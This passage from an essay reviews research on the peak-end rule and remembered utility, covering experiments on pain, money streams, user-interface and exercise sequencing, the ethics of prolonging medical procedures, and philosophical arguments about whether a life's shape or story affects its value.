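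The scenes mattered when the question was about only part of the film. In a second study, the researchers asked 91 students about a possible film centred on a well-liked minor character. Their memories of that character's scenes predicted their interest better than their rating of the whole film did (standardised coefficients of 0.63 and 0.17). People apparently use their overall verdict by default and recall particular moments when they want to repeat only part of an experience.

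### Changing the memory

To test whether memory causes choices, researchers need to change what people remember without changing what they experienced. Emily Garbinsky, Carey Morewedge and Baba Shiv came close to this in a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's the Last Bite That Keeps You Coming Back for More*. Participants rated each ounce of juice as they drank it, and some saw reminders of their earlier ratings. Those who saw reminders remembered more accurately how much they had enjoyed the first ounce, and they chose to receive a free container of juice sooner than those who didn't.

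The same researchers gave 134 students either 3 or 15 crackers. Students who ate 15 enjoyed the last one less and typically asked for their free box of crackers later. They could still have been tired of crackers when they chose. The juice experiment is harder to explain this way, because the two groups drank the same amount but saw different things while drinking. However, the reminders may have changed how the later sips felt, and very little is at stake in a choice about free juice.

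In Read and Loewenstein (1999), *Enduring Pain for Money*, 68 students and staff at the University of Illinois kept a hand in ice water at about 2°C for 30 seconds while loosening and tightening a nut on a bolt. Another 14 people only saw the bucket and heard what the others had done. Everyone then accepted or refused fifteen offers, each paying $1, $3 or $5 for one, three, five, seven or nine minutes in the water. A random draw later picked one offer to carry out, so people who accepted an offer might have to go through with it.

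Some of the 68 participants thought the study was about manual dexterity, which distracted them from the cold. The others knew it was about how people perceive and remember cold. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to consider the offers immediately or a week later.

| | Offers accepted, asked at once | Offers accepted, asked a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the cold | 4.7 | 3.9 |
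| Attention on the task | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Heard a description only | 9.9 | – |

Distracted people accepted more than twice as many offers if they had waited a week. There were only 37 of them, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The delay made no reliable difference for people who had attended to the cold. Read and Loewenstein suggest that people who attend to the sensation of pain can store a description of it, while distracted people mainly experience the distress it causes, which they can't feel again by remembering it. They also cite a study of pregnant women who had given birth before. Many said they didn't want an anaesthetic for the next birth, and later changed their minds.

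The delay changed people's choices without changing the pain they had already felt, as the argument from memory predicts. But the experiment also suggests that a rating misses part of what people retain. The people who had only heard a description expected about as much pain as the others reported feeling, but they accepted more than twice as many offers. They may have meant something milder by the same number, or feeling the cold may have taught the others something that the seven-point scale didn't measure.

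Read and Loewenstein asked everyone about the offers again a week after the first time. Half of the participants accepted the same number as before. Distracted people who had first answered straight after the ice water now accepted 3.1 offers, still well below the 5.6 that others accepted when answering for the first time after a week. Both groups were by then recalling the same pain after the same delay, so the first group seems to have remembered its earlier answers as well as the pain.

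### How much each past moment counts

It is easier to estimate how people weigh past moments with money than with pain, because the total value of a set of coins is much less open to dispute. In *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2015) had men watch two streams of virtual coins of different sizes, at about three coins a second, and then choose which stream to keep. The men had already bid for single coins in an auction, so the researchers knew what each size was worth to them. In most pairs, one stream contained all the coins of the other and a few more, and one stream tended to rise in value while the other fell. The men never saw the chosen stream again, so a good ending had no value to them beyond its coins.

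In the version that balanced length against direction, 32 men chose the less valuable stream 21% of the time. The rate was 13% when the longer stream rose and 29% when it fell.

Vestergaard and Schultz explain this with a "leaky integrator", a running total that loses a fixed share of its value as each coin arrives:

new total = (1 − *a*) × old total + value of the new coin.

This rule adds up the moments, unlike the dental patient's running judgment, so extra coins raise the total. A leak can still make the poorer stream look better, as the following invented example shows.

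| Stream | Coins | True total | Total with a 5% leak | Total with a 20% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, falling | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Shorter, rising | 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

Eight of the 32 men showed no leak. In the other 24, the total decayed with an average time constant of 12.2 seconds, or about 3% per coin. At that rate, the first coin in a stream of 19 counts for about 60% as much as the last. Men with a leak chose the less valuable stream 24% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. Of six models, the leak model fitted 13 men best and a simple preference for rising streams fitted eight others best, so the men who chose badly may have done so for different reasons.

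In a separate experiment with 20 men, the average value of a stream again affected choices most, with a coefficient of 2.79 compared with 0.30 for its last coin. A high first coin slightly reduced a stream's appeal (−0.43), presumably because the coins that followed looked like a decline.

Vestergaard and Schultz later repeated the task with 27 men in a brain scanner (*Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*, 2020). Ten of the men chose nearly as well as possible, making errors in 11% of choices, while the other 17 made errors in 27%. Activity in the amygdala followed the full value of a stream, and activity in the anterior insula followed how much the men marked it down for declining. This complicates the premise that people retain only a biased summary. If the brain also registers the correct total, some bad choices happen because another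 signal outweighs it.

A leak this fast can't explain how people choose between holidays. With a time constant of 12.2 seconds, a moment half a minute old would count for less than a tenth as much as the present one, and everything before the last evening would count for almost nothing. The extra weight on recent events may also be temporary. *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?* describes experiments in which dogs and horses followed the latest rewards when they chose soon afterwards, but after a delay chose the option with the better unweighted average. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, note that a rule of this kind predicts animals' choices well for delays under 48 hours, but less well for longer ones.

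### Learning and choosing without a remembered rating

The amnesic man with two toasters might learn to avoid the one that shocks him. *Emotion-based learning*, a review of a gambling task in which players learn from wins and losses which decks of cards pay off, describes a profoundly amnesic patient, SL. Over three weeks he did as well as people with healthy memories, although he could not recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. Not all amnesic patients can do this. Kahneman and colleagues could count such learning as remembered utility, since they allow researchers to infer it from what people approach and avoid. The premise that people learn only from what they retain would still hold, but it would have little to do with peaks and endings, because SL had no overall rating to give.

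Habits weaken the link further. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, conclude from experience sampling that much of what people do each day is habit, set off by familiar surroundings. In a field experiment reported in Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), *The Pull of the Past*, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, though they would presumably have rated the stale popcorn badly. How much they liked the popcorn made little difference to how much they ate, and the habit appeared only in a cinema.

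People can also repeat a decision because they remember making it. The review *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* gives the example of someone who faces much the same decision as last week and doesn't think evaluating the options again is worth the effort. This strategy relies on memory of the choice rather than of how it turned out. The people who gave Read and Loewenstein the same answers twice may have been doing this.

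For experiences that are new to them, people need descriptions or advice. Descriptions can supply information that memory leaves out, such as duration. In the ice-water experiment, participants accepted fewer offers when the stated time in the water was longer. Advice is often better than people think. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports an experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man made far more accurate predictions than those who saw his profile and photograph, yet both groups wanted the profile for their next date. However, a stranger's rating is also a remembered utility, so people who take advice may replace their own memory distortions with someone else's.

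Finally, people often choose experiences for reasons other than enjoyment. In *Productivity Orientation and the Consumption of Collectable Experiences*, Keinan and Kivetz (2011) examine why people stay in freezing ice hotels or order bacon ice cream while expecting to enjoy them less than the alternatives. They propose that people want to use their time productively and treat unusual experiences as accomplishments to collect. Someone with this motive could remember the ice hotel fondly but never return, because they have already collected it. Conversely, a patient whose colonoscopy was horrible may return for another because a doctor found a polyp.

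### How much of repeat behaviour does the rating explain?

The rating explains a lot about people's stated wishes (72% in the film study). That figure is probably near the upper limit, since the students gave the rating and stated their wishes in the same session, on similar scales, with almost nothing at stake. In the cold-water experiment, the students' comparisons of overall discomfort, made after they had chosen, account for 64% of the variation in their choices, but the students had nothing else on which to base those choices.

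The colonoscopy trial recorded whether patients went back, but the gentler ending improved their memories too little to show whether memory determined that choice. If memory alone decided who returned, so that every patient whose memory was better than some threshold came back, an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation would raise the return rate from 48% to about 56%. The confidence interval for the actual rate after the gentler ending is roughly 45% to 59%, so the trial is compatible both with memory alone deciding who returned and with memory having no effect.

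## Designing better endings in medicine, services and products

Doctors, teachers and software designers often want people to come back, so how an experience ends matters to them. They can change an ending in three ways, which affect total utility differently.

| Change | Example | Effect on total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the same moments | Doing the hardest part of a workout first | None, if each moment feels the same in its new place |
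| Improving the last moment | A friendlier final screen in an app | Higher |
| Adding a milder stretch | Leaving a colonoscope at rest for a few extra minutes | Lower, if the extra time is unpleasant |

Improving the last moment makes the experience better and perhaps the memory too. Mild discomfort added at the end can improve the memory only by making the experience worse, so evidence that it improves the memory doesn't by itself justify adding it.

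### Reordering the same moments

Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2017), in *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference*, asked 73 students to drag a square onto a target with a mouse. The square snapped into place in easy tasks, but in annoying tasks it jumped away from the target and the student had to pick it up again while holding down a key. Each sequence had 12 ordinary tasks plus four easy or four annoying ones, and the researchers varied only where those four came. Each student compared pairs of sequences, either all with easy tasks or all with annoying ones, and chose which sequence in each pair they would rather repeat.

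| Preferred sequence, if endings count most | Alternative | Share choosing it | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks last | Easy tasks first | 68% | 0.047 |
| Easy tasks last | Easy tasks in the middle | 81% | less than 0.001 |
| Annoying tasks first | Annoying tasks last | 74% | 0.006 |
| Annoying tasks in the middle | Annoying tasks last | 60% | 0.31 |

The sequences in each pair had the same tasks, so the sum, average and peak should have been about equal, and any preference must have come from the order. Students tended to favour the better ending. Starting well gave no advantage over having the easy tasks in the middle (51% against 49%). However, the researchers made six comparisons, and only the 81% and 74% results would remain significant after a strict correction for that number of tests. In an earlier experiment with 46 students and more varied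 sequences, 63% chose the better ending in both comparisons, which could be due to chance.

Other computer tasks have given weaker results. In *Examining the Peak-End Effects of Subjective Experience*, Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2015) had people set 25 sliders, spread unevenly over five screens, to exact values. Preferences followed the peak-end rule when the researchers changed the workload at both the peak and the end, but changing only one had no reliable effect. A 2016 study of computer games by Gutwin and others found the expected preference in one of eight comparisons. Cockburn and colleagues suspect that dragging squares and setting sliders produce feelings too mild for the order to matter much. This is plausible, and it means designers can't expect a large gain from rearranging an ordinary form.

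In *Can You Have Your Vigorous Exercise and Enjoy It Too?*, Zenko, Ekkekakis and Ariely (2016) randomly assigned 46 adults to one of two 15-minute sessions on a recumbent bicycle. In one, the workload rose from zero to 120% of the power at which a person's breathing becomes noticeably heavier, and in the other it fell from 120% to zero. People whose session got easier enjoyed it more, remembered it as more pleasant and expected more pleasure from future exercise. How quickly pleasure rose or fell during a session accounted for 35% to 46% of the variation in remembered and expected pleasure, measured from 15 minutes to seven days afterwards.

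The two sessions demanded the same total work, but reversing the order probably changed how the moments felt. Hard effort feels different on fresh legs than on tired ones, and according to Iowa State University's *High intensity workouts send wrong message says Iowa State professor*, people whose session got harder felt progressively worse. The easier ending may therefore have raised total utility as well as remembered utility. The figures for the slope also can't show that the trend mattered more than the last moment, because the sessions with improving trends also ended gently. Either way, starting hard and easing off requires no extra work. Ratings of pleasure can't show whether people who follow this advice exercise more often.

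### Improving the last moment

In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) redesigned two pages of a Chinese word-learning app. The first congratulates users on finishing the day's words, and the next, which ends the session, lets them check in for the day. The researchers chose the congratulations page as the likely peak because 6 of 16 students in a previous experiment had given it their highest rating. They made four versions, with warmer colours and cartoon characters on either page, both or neither, and randomly assigned 56 students to them. After learning eight words, the students watched a recording of their session and rated each page, then rated the whole session from −4 to 4.

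The peak-end rule predicts the overall ratings quite well. The predictions below use the average ratings of the two pages and treat the higher-rated page as the peak.

| Redesigned page | Overall rating | Rough peak-end prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Congratulations page | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Check-in page | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Both | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Redesigning both pages helped little more than redesigning one. Xie and Li suggest that ratings may have approached a ceiling, or that people can only take in so many pleasant cues. The peak-end rule could also explain this. The redesigned check-in page scored higher than the old congratulations page, so it could be both the peak and the end, and improving the congratulations page as well then added less.

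A plain average would predict much smaller gains. The session had about 19 pages, so improving one of them by a little over a point should raise the average by less than 0.1. The result is some of the clearest evidence for the rule in an everyday product, but each group had only 14 students, and the procedure favoured the ending. Students gave their overall rating just after rewatching their session, which finished with the check-in page.

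Students who saw both new pages also recalled 96% of the eight words, compared with 88% for those who saw neither, a difference of about two-thirds of a word. The redesigned pages appeared after the students had finished learning, so they could have helped only by improving mood or effort during the test. Xie and Li treat the result as preliminary.

Some of the evidence on better endings in clinics comes from surveys. Li and colleagues asked outpatients to rate each part of a visit and to say whether they intended to return. The ending included the doctor's instructions, a printed reminder with a QR code and an explanation by staff. The ending matters in practice because many patients prepare herbal medicine at home, and 55% worried about forgetting what they had been told. Patients rated the ending about as highly as the rest of the visit. Their ratings of it correlated with the intention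 to return at 0.71, about the same as ratings of the consultation process (0.73) and of the moments designated as peaks (0.71).

Li and colleagues estimate that trust in the doctor accounts for 43% of the link between a good ending and the intention to return. The estimate assumes that the ending affects trust, which then affects the intention. But patients who already trusted their doctor may have judged the ending more kindly, and a survey at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right. Similarly, the 114 patients who had scanned the QR code or planned to do so gave the ending 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the others, but this doesn't show that scanning the code made visits worse. Li and colleagues suggest that patients dissatisfied with the explanation they got in person may have looked for more information online.

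### Adding an easier stretch

Bridgid Finn reported in 2010 that, as in the cold-water experiment, people remember a longer session of effortful study as better if the extra part is easier. Tech & Learning's *The Remembered Success Effect* describes later work by Finn, David Miele and others on schoolwork. Students preferred hard tasks with extra, easier questions to the hard tasks alone, whether the easier questions came at the end or at the beginning. The ending can't explain the preference when the easier questions came first, but students may have been judging by an average or by their memory of how often they succeeded.

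The milder ending added to an unpleasant experience can be long. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a study in which Hoogerheide and Paas gave primary school children 30 extremely difficult English–Dutch word pairs followed by 21 moderately difficult ones. That is 70 per cent more word pairs to study, but unlike extra time in cold water, the extra study can also teach the children something. *Remembered utility of unpleasant and pleasant learning experiences* (2012) reports Hoogerheide and Paas's two experiments, one on unpleasant study and one on pleasant study.

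In *The Easy Addendum Effect*, Lai, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) measured how adding easier tasks affects perceived effort and later behaviour. In three experiments, one group of students did a set of hard tasks and another did the same set followed by a few easy ones.

| Hard tasks | Easy tasks added | Students | Perceived difficulty without and with the addition | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
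| Nine strong squeezes of a hand grip | Three weaker squeezes | 255 | 4.3 and 3.9 out of 7 | 0.29 |
| Ten rounds of alphabetising similar book titles | Three rounds with fewer, dissimilar titles | 201 | 6.1 and 5.4 out of 9 | 0.36 |
| Four complicated customer emails to answer | Two simple emails | 273 | 3.9 and 3.1 out of 7 | 0.58 |

The email experiment also gave students a real choice of whether to answer four more emails for extra course credit. Of those who had finished with easy emails, 74% did, compared with 61% of the others. This difference in behaviour is larger than the one in the colonoscopy trial and less likely to be due to chance. However, students who had just answered two easy emails may reasonably have expected some of the next four to be easy too, and continued for that reason rather than because they misremembered how hard the job was.

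Lai and colleagues explain the effect by averaging. People add up similar things but tend to average things from different categories, which is why they estimate that a hamburger with a salad has fewer calories than the hamburger alone. As this explanation predicts, the effect was weaker when people saw the tasks as belonging to a single category. The explanation doesn't assume that people give the ending special weight, and because all three experiments put the easy tasks last, they can't show whether the position mattered.

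### Advice to designers

The average of an experience predicts ratings about as well as the peak and the end do, and better in daily life, so a designer who ignores the middle ignores much of what people will remember. Laws of UX's *Peak-End Rule*, a summary for interface designers, recommends close attention to the most intense points and the final moments of a user's journey. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen goes further in *The Peak–End Rule*, telling designers that the uneventful steps in between might as well never have happened. The evidence doesn't support this, and Nielsen partly concedes the point by warning that slow, tedious steps still need fixing when people repeat them every day.

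His more specific advice holds up better. Putting identity checks and paperwork early fits the students' preference for having annoying tasks first. Repairing the worst moment makes sense whether people remember the peak, the average or the total, and it also improves the experience itself. Ratings of the word-learning app support polishing the final screen, though people gave those ratings only minutes later.

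Nielsen also warns that confetti on the last screen won't make up for an infuriating failure, because the failure is the peak. The warning is probably right, but the peak-end formula doesn't quite imply it. If the failure rates −4 and the final screen +4, their average is zero, so a delightful enough ending would cancel the failure in memory. The customer's total experience would still include all the frustration, so a company that relies on ratings collected after the last screen could believe it had solved a problem that customers were still having.

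### The ethics of prolonging a painful procedure

A hospital could do something similar with pain, and the patient would be worse off during the procedure. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, examines whether doctors may add a mild but unpleasant stretch to the end of an examination so that patients will remember it more favourably. The argument in favour has four premises:

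1. A milder final stretch gives patients a better memory of the procedure.
2. Patients with a better memory are more likely to return when they need the procedure again.
3. Returning improves their health, because doctors can find and treat disease earlier.
4. The added discomfort is small compared with this benefit.

The colonoscopy trial supports the premise about memory more strongly than the premise about returning. Armitage and Nielsen both write that patients returned more often after the extended ending, but the difference of five percentage points could be due to chance.

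If that difference is accurate, doctors would have to extend 20 examinations to gain one extra return. If each extension adds about a minute at a pain of 1 or 2, the 20 extensions together add 20 to 40 units of pain (rating times minutes), less than half the pain of one ordinary colonoscopy. That seems worthwhile if the extra visit catches an early cancer. But the extra returns came from patients with few medical reasons to come back, so those visits may have been the least useful. Armitage also suggests that a better memory of a colonoscopy might make people more willing to have other unpleasant procedures, such as cervical screening, but acknowledges that nobody has evidence for this.

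Armitage thinks the practice is also fair to other patients, because treating disease early is usually cheaper and the groups with the lowest uptake of screening would gain the most. However, an extra two minutes per patient adds up to the length of an average colonoscopy after about 13 patients, so a busy clinic could lose an appointment.

The case against is about consent:

1. Patients are likely to care about extra minutes of pain that bring no immediate medical benefit.
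2. Doctors must tell patients about decisions that they are likely to find significant.
3. Telling patients why the procedure is longer might weaken the effect on memory.
4. So doctors must either withhold something that patients are entitled to know or offer an extension that may not work.

Armitage accepts that doctors needn't explain everything, since they routinely tell patients to fast before surgery without saying why. Prolonging pain is different because many patients would want a say in it. A doctor who decides for them is acting paternalistically, even with good intentions. Armitage also doesn't think prolonging pain this way counts as a "nudge", a way of steering people that leaves them free to choose otherwise, because patients can't refuse an extension they don't know about.

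The premise that disclosure might spoil the effect is the least certain. Armitage compares the effect with that of a placebo, which may work less well once patients know what it is. But a placebo depends largely on what the patient believes, whereas the last minutes of an extended colonoscopy do hurt less than the ones before, and patients who know the purpose would still feel that difference. However, an explanation would draw attention to the added time, and people who attend to duration give it more weight. The colonoscopy trial can't settle this because none of its patients knew which ending they were getting.

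Armitage also doubts that doctors can show the harm is smaller than the benefit, because they would have to ask patients about the harm, which would reveal the extension. This seems too strong, since researchers can measure the added pain without revealing the extension, as they did in the colonoscopy trial. But pain ratings don't measure how much a particular patient would mind accepting that pain for a better memory, so someone would have to ask the patient.

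Doctors sometimes justify a harmful side effect by the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act if it is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the good effect is impossible without the harm, and the harm is not disproportionate. Armitage argues that prolonging a procedure fails the condition about intention, since the doctor uses pain as a means to a better memory. A defender could reply that the doctor is using the mildness of the last minutes, not the pain that remains in them, since painless minutes should leave a memory at least as good.

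Even with that reply, the argument fails, because the doctrine also requires that there be no less harmful way to achieve the benefit. Armitage points out that many patients return anyway, that there are other ways to increase attendance, and that reducing the peak may improve memory more than changing the end. Stronger pain relief at the worst moment would make the procedure less painful and the memory of it less unpleasant. It would also suit procedures that doctors can't easily prolong, such as taking a sample of bone marrow. Drugs have risks, and Armitage leaves the ethics of pain relief for separate analysis, but doctors can tell patients exactly what the pain relief is for.

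If relief is not enough, the doctor could describe the extension beforehand and let the patient choose. Some people would accept an extra minute or two to make the next examination less daunting, while others would want the instrument out at once. A trial could randomly assign patients to an ordinary ending, an extension they learn about only afterwards, or one explained in advance, and compare their memories. Patients would have to agree beforehand to not being told everything, as they did in the Toronto trial. If the explained extension worked as well as the unexplained one, doctors would have no reason to keep it secret.

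## Judging whole lives by their peaks and endings

Nobody can rate their own life after it ends, as a patient can rate a colonoscopy, so psychologists who study how people judge whole lives ask readers to rate the lives of invented people from short descriptions. Readers seem to judge these lives much as people judge films and cold water, and some philosophers think it is partly right to judge lives this way.

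### Five more years for Jen

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) report three studies of this kind in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*. One invented person, Jen, never married or had children, was extremely happy all her life and died instantly in a car crash. According to LitCharts, some readers learned that she died at 30 and others that she died at 60. In other versions she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the earlier ones.

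Readers thought Jen's life contained about the same total happiness whether she died at 30 or 60, but the five extra years lowered their ratings. Diener and colleagues named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Conversely, readers found a terrible life more desirable if it went on for some moderately bad years than if it ended abruptly. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

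Suppose that each of Jen's very happy years scores 8 and each of the milder ones 2:

| Jen dies at | Sum of the years | Plain average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 240 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 35, after five milder years | 250 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 60 | 480 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 65, after five milder years | 490 | 7.5 | 5 |

The readers were clearly not adding up the years, but their ratings fit either a plain average of all the years or an average of the peak and the end. The position of the milder years can distinguish the two, because it makes no difference to a plain average. Diener and colleagues found that moderately intense years had a weaker effect in the middle of a life than at its end, so the ending must have counted for more than its share of a plain average. But milder years at the end also turn a steady life into a declining one, so the trend, rather than the last moment, could be responsible.

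Kahneman's explanation, quoted in Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, is that readers represented Jen's life by "a prototypical slice of time". This applies the representative moment from the film-clip studies to decades of life. But inattention to duration explains Jen's case less well than it explains the cold-water results. The preference for extra discomfort in cold water almost vanishes when people see the options side by side. Kahneman expected something similar with Jen, but wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that he was wrong, because people who judged both versions in immediate succession still thought the extra years made the life worse.

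Readers may believe that a life is worse if it becomes less happy toward the end. They may also have assumed that a woman who is extremely happy for 30 years and then only slightly happy has lost something. Direct replications are hard to find, so it matters how far this kind of rating can be trusted.

### News after the funeral

Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, provide a good test because they compared versions of a life that differ only after death, so the person's experience is the same in both. They asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 18 short lives from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug at 35 that cures a painful disease, and people praise him until he dies at 75. In a second version, people learn after his death that the drug causes birth defects and has done more harm than good. Jose, a political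 activist, goes to prison as a traitor at 35 and dies there at 75. In the second version of his life, his country honours him as a hero after his death. An ordinary life with a job, a family and fly-fishing served as a comparison.

| Life | How good | Total happiness | Total unhappiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, up to his death | 86.0 | 84.8 | 18.4 |
| Alex, discredited afterwards | 57.9 | 71.7 | 31.6 |
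| Jose, up to his death | 24.6 | 30.0 | 71.1 |
| Jose, honoured afterwards | 46.1 | 38.8 | 64.8 |
| The ordinary life | 68.1 | 79.1 | 22.9 |

The changes in how good the lives seemed are large (1.15 standard deviations for Alex and 0.79 for Jose) and easy to defend. Alex wanted to cure people but ended up harming them, so someone could reasonably think his life went worse. The changes in judged happiness are about half as large and much harder to defend, since Alex died without hearing about the birth defects.

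Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students' overall impression of a life influenced their answers about happiness, that some students did not take "happiness" to mean the sum of what Alex felt, or that they could not set aside something they knew and he didn't. If any of these explanations is right, a rating of the "total happiness" in an invented life partly reflects how good the reader thinks the life was. The readers who rated Jen's life answered the same kind of question, so their lower ratings don't show that they miscounted her happiness.

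The students saw both versions of each life, which may have suggested that the added news ought to matter. However, they could not look back at their earlier answers, and when the ordinary life came up a second time, its average rating for goodness moved by only 2.9 points. Religious students did not respond more strongly than others to news after death. The students were also not simply rewarding a good story. A separate group of 38 rated how interesting a film or book each life would make, and these ratings had almost no relation to how good the lives seemed (a correlation of 0.06). Jose's life with its late vindication was rated the most interesting as a film or book, but it was still rated one of the worst lives.

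Endings also affect judgments of character. *"End-of-life" biases in moral evaluations of others* (Newman, Lockhart and Keil, 2010) reports four experiments in which people gave heavy weight to how somebody behaved at the end of life, even when the person had behaved in the opposite way for far longer. This happened only when the person changed on purpose and died right afterwards. Recency alone would not explain this, since an unintended change would be just as fresh in the reader's mind. Newman and colleagues conclude that readers take the late change as a sign of the person's "true self". A reader who thinks this way judges the whole life by the part that seems most revealing, rather than by averaging its moments.

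### Velleman's two lives

The philosopher David Velleman had already argued, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), that adding up moments is the wrong way to value a life. He describes one life that begins in deprivation, passes through years of struggle, and arrives at success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and slides through disasters into a miserable old age. Each moment of one life matches an equally good moment in the other. The argument runs:

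1. The two lives contain the same sum of momentary well-being.
2. If the value of a life were that sum, the two would be equally good.
3. The life that improves is better.
4. So the value of a life is not the sum of its moments.

Velleman offers the third premise as a plausible judgment but doesn't insist on it, because he needs only some pair of lives that have equal sums and differ in value. He adds that if lives were sums, a happy childhood would limit how badly a life could turn out, yet nobody who has read the first chapters of a biography thinks, "He's already fifteen years to the good".

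Another philosopher, Michael Slote, had compared a politician who comes to power late with one who succeeds young and then loses office, and concluded that later goods count for more. Velleman argues instead that the order of events matters because later events change what earlier ones mean. If the politician knew only that he would have ten good years, he would hardly care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would care whether they completed a long rise or came before a fall. An election victory makes his years of struggle worthwhile. A lottery win that let him retire young might make him just as well off from day to day, but his struggle would have been pointless.

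Velleman's clearest example compares two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the same ten unhappy years lead to happiness with the same partner. Day by day the two lives are equally good, but Velleman thinks the second is better because the bad years were the foundation of the good ones and weren't wasted. He does not claim that the bad years felt any less bad, or even that the person was better off during them. He concludes that people have two separate interests, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life, and that no formula can work out how good a life is from how well off the person was at each moment.

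Velleman compares deciding when to die to deciding how to end a story, and on this view a person could rationally be ready to die with some good weeks still to come. This does not vindicate the readers who preferred Jen's shorter life, because they knew almost nothing of her story except how happy each part was, and Velleman thinks that levels of happiness and their order are not enough to settle how good a life is.

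### What the additive view can answer

Somebody who thinks that a life is worth the sum of its moments can try to explain the intuition away:

1. People favour experiences that improve or end well even when this leaves them worse off, as with the longer cold-water trial.
2. The same habit would make an improving life seem better whether or not its shape had any value.
3. So the fact that it seems better is little evidence that shape has value.

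This explanation can't rely on duration neglect alone, since Velleman's two lives are equally long. It has to rely on the weight that people give to endings and trends. That is a serious challenge to the example of the two lives but not to the marriages, which have the same peak, ending, average and slope. The peak-end rule therefore can't explain why the second marriage story seems better.

Defenders of the additive view can also reply that people do not imagine equal sums, because they may assume that success feels better to an adult than to a child, or that misery is worse in old age. Velleman answers that people asked for their reasons would not say this. They would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. His answer relies heavily on the reasons people give, but people's picture of the feelings can evidently shift to fit their overall verdict. The cold-water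 students tended to misremember how cold the longer trial had been, and the students who read about Alex changed their estimate of his happiness because of something he never knew.

Feldman, who defends adding up pleasure, argues that if people notice their lives improving, they enjoy it, and the sum already includes that enjoyment. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the improvement does them any good. This second part of the argument will convince only those who think nothing can be good or bad for people unless they feel it. The usual counterexample is a woman whose seemingly devoted partner was secretly using her.

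*It's Not the Slope that Matters* offers a different explanation that doesn't depend on hedonism. It compares two versions of Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button lives in the normal order, and the five stages of his life contain 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of well-being. Backwards Button has the same stages in reverse, so each life totals 52. If each man could exchange his remaining stages for the other's after two stages, Backwards Button would finish with 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 80, and Forwards Button would finish with 2 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 24. It therefore makes sense for someone partway through a life to want the rising path from then on, because it contains more well-being. People may mistake this sensible wish for a view about which complete life is better.

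The paper also describes a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five happy ones. It would be strange to refuse in order to preserve the upward slope of one's life. This shows that the slope matters less than five years of happiness, but it could still matter a little.

### Is it the slope or the story?

Some philosophers think the slope itself has value. Joshua Glasgow argued in 2013 that being worse off than you used to be is bad, in addition to the badness of your present state. He accepts that this extra harm is small, probably never large enough to make it wrong to benefit somebody who is about to suffer. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* replies that failing to gain something can be just as regrettable as losing it, and that an improving life contains many such failures in its early years.

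Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, agrees with Velleman that relations between events are what count, and tests the rival views on cases where there is a slope but hardly any story:

- Somebody enjoys a football party on Friday and is hungover for the rest of the weekend. Somebody else is hungover first and has the party on Sunday.
- Two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that give them nothing but pleasure, rising for one and falling for the other.
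- Two people with equally successful lives drink a weekly glass of wine, and over the years one comes to enjoy it more and the other less.

In each case Dorsey finds the improving version no better, though it would be better if slopes or later goods had value in themselves. Dorsey also compares two real sporting lives, those of Jack McKeon, who won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, and John Riggins, a football star who peaked at 33. Riggins's life is not worse for having peaked early, because that is when football players peak. An upward slope is therefore only an imperfect sign that a person's long-term projects succeeded.

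The weekend case may be weaker evidence than Dorsey thinks. The museum visitors who wanted to get the weekend with the aunt over first preferred a short sequence that improved, but dread and anticipation could explain that preference even if the improving sequence is not better in itself.

Dorsey's more surprising claim is that the value of a life could still be a sum even if the story matters. Velleman assumes that an event's place in the story cannot affect how well off a person is at the time, but Dorsey disagrees. Winning the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, is better at that very moment for someone who has worked for it for years than for someone who wins it by a fluke. By the same reasoning, O. J. Simpson's Heisman win was worth less to him when it happened because of his later disgrace. If the value of each moment already reflects its place in the story,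 those values can be added up, and the total will rank lives as Velleman would.

Dorsey's view preserves the idea that a life's value is the sum of its moments, but not Kahneman's total utility, since no report from Simpson on the day of the award could have reflected a murder trial decades later. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* sides with the philosopher James Brown, who argues against Dorsey that hedonists and others who add up moments cannot account for the value of shape. The objection seems right for hedonists, since no one could record the value of Dorsey's moments with a knob as they happened.

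### What readers' ratings can settle

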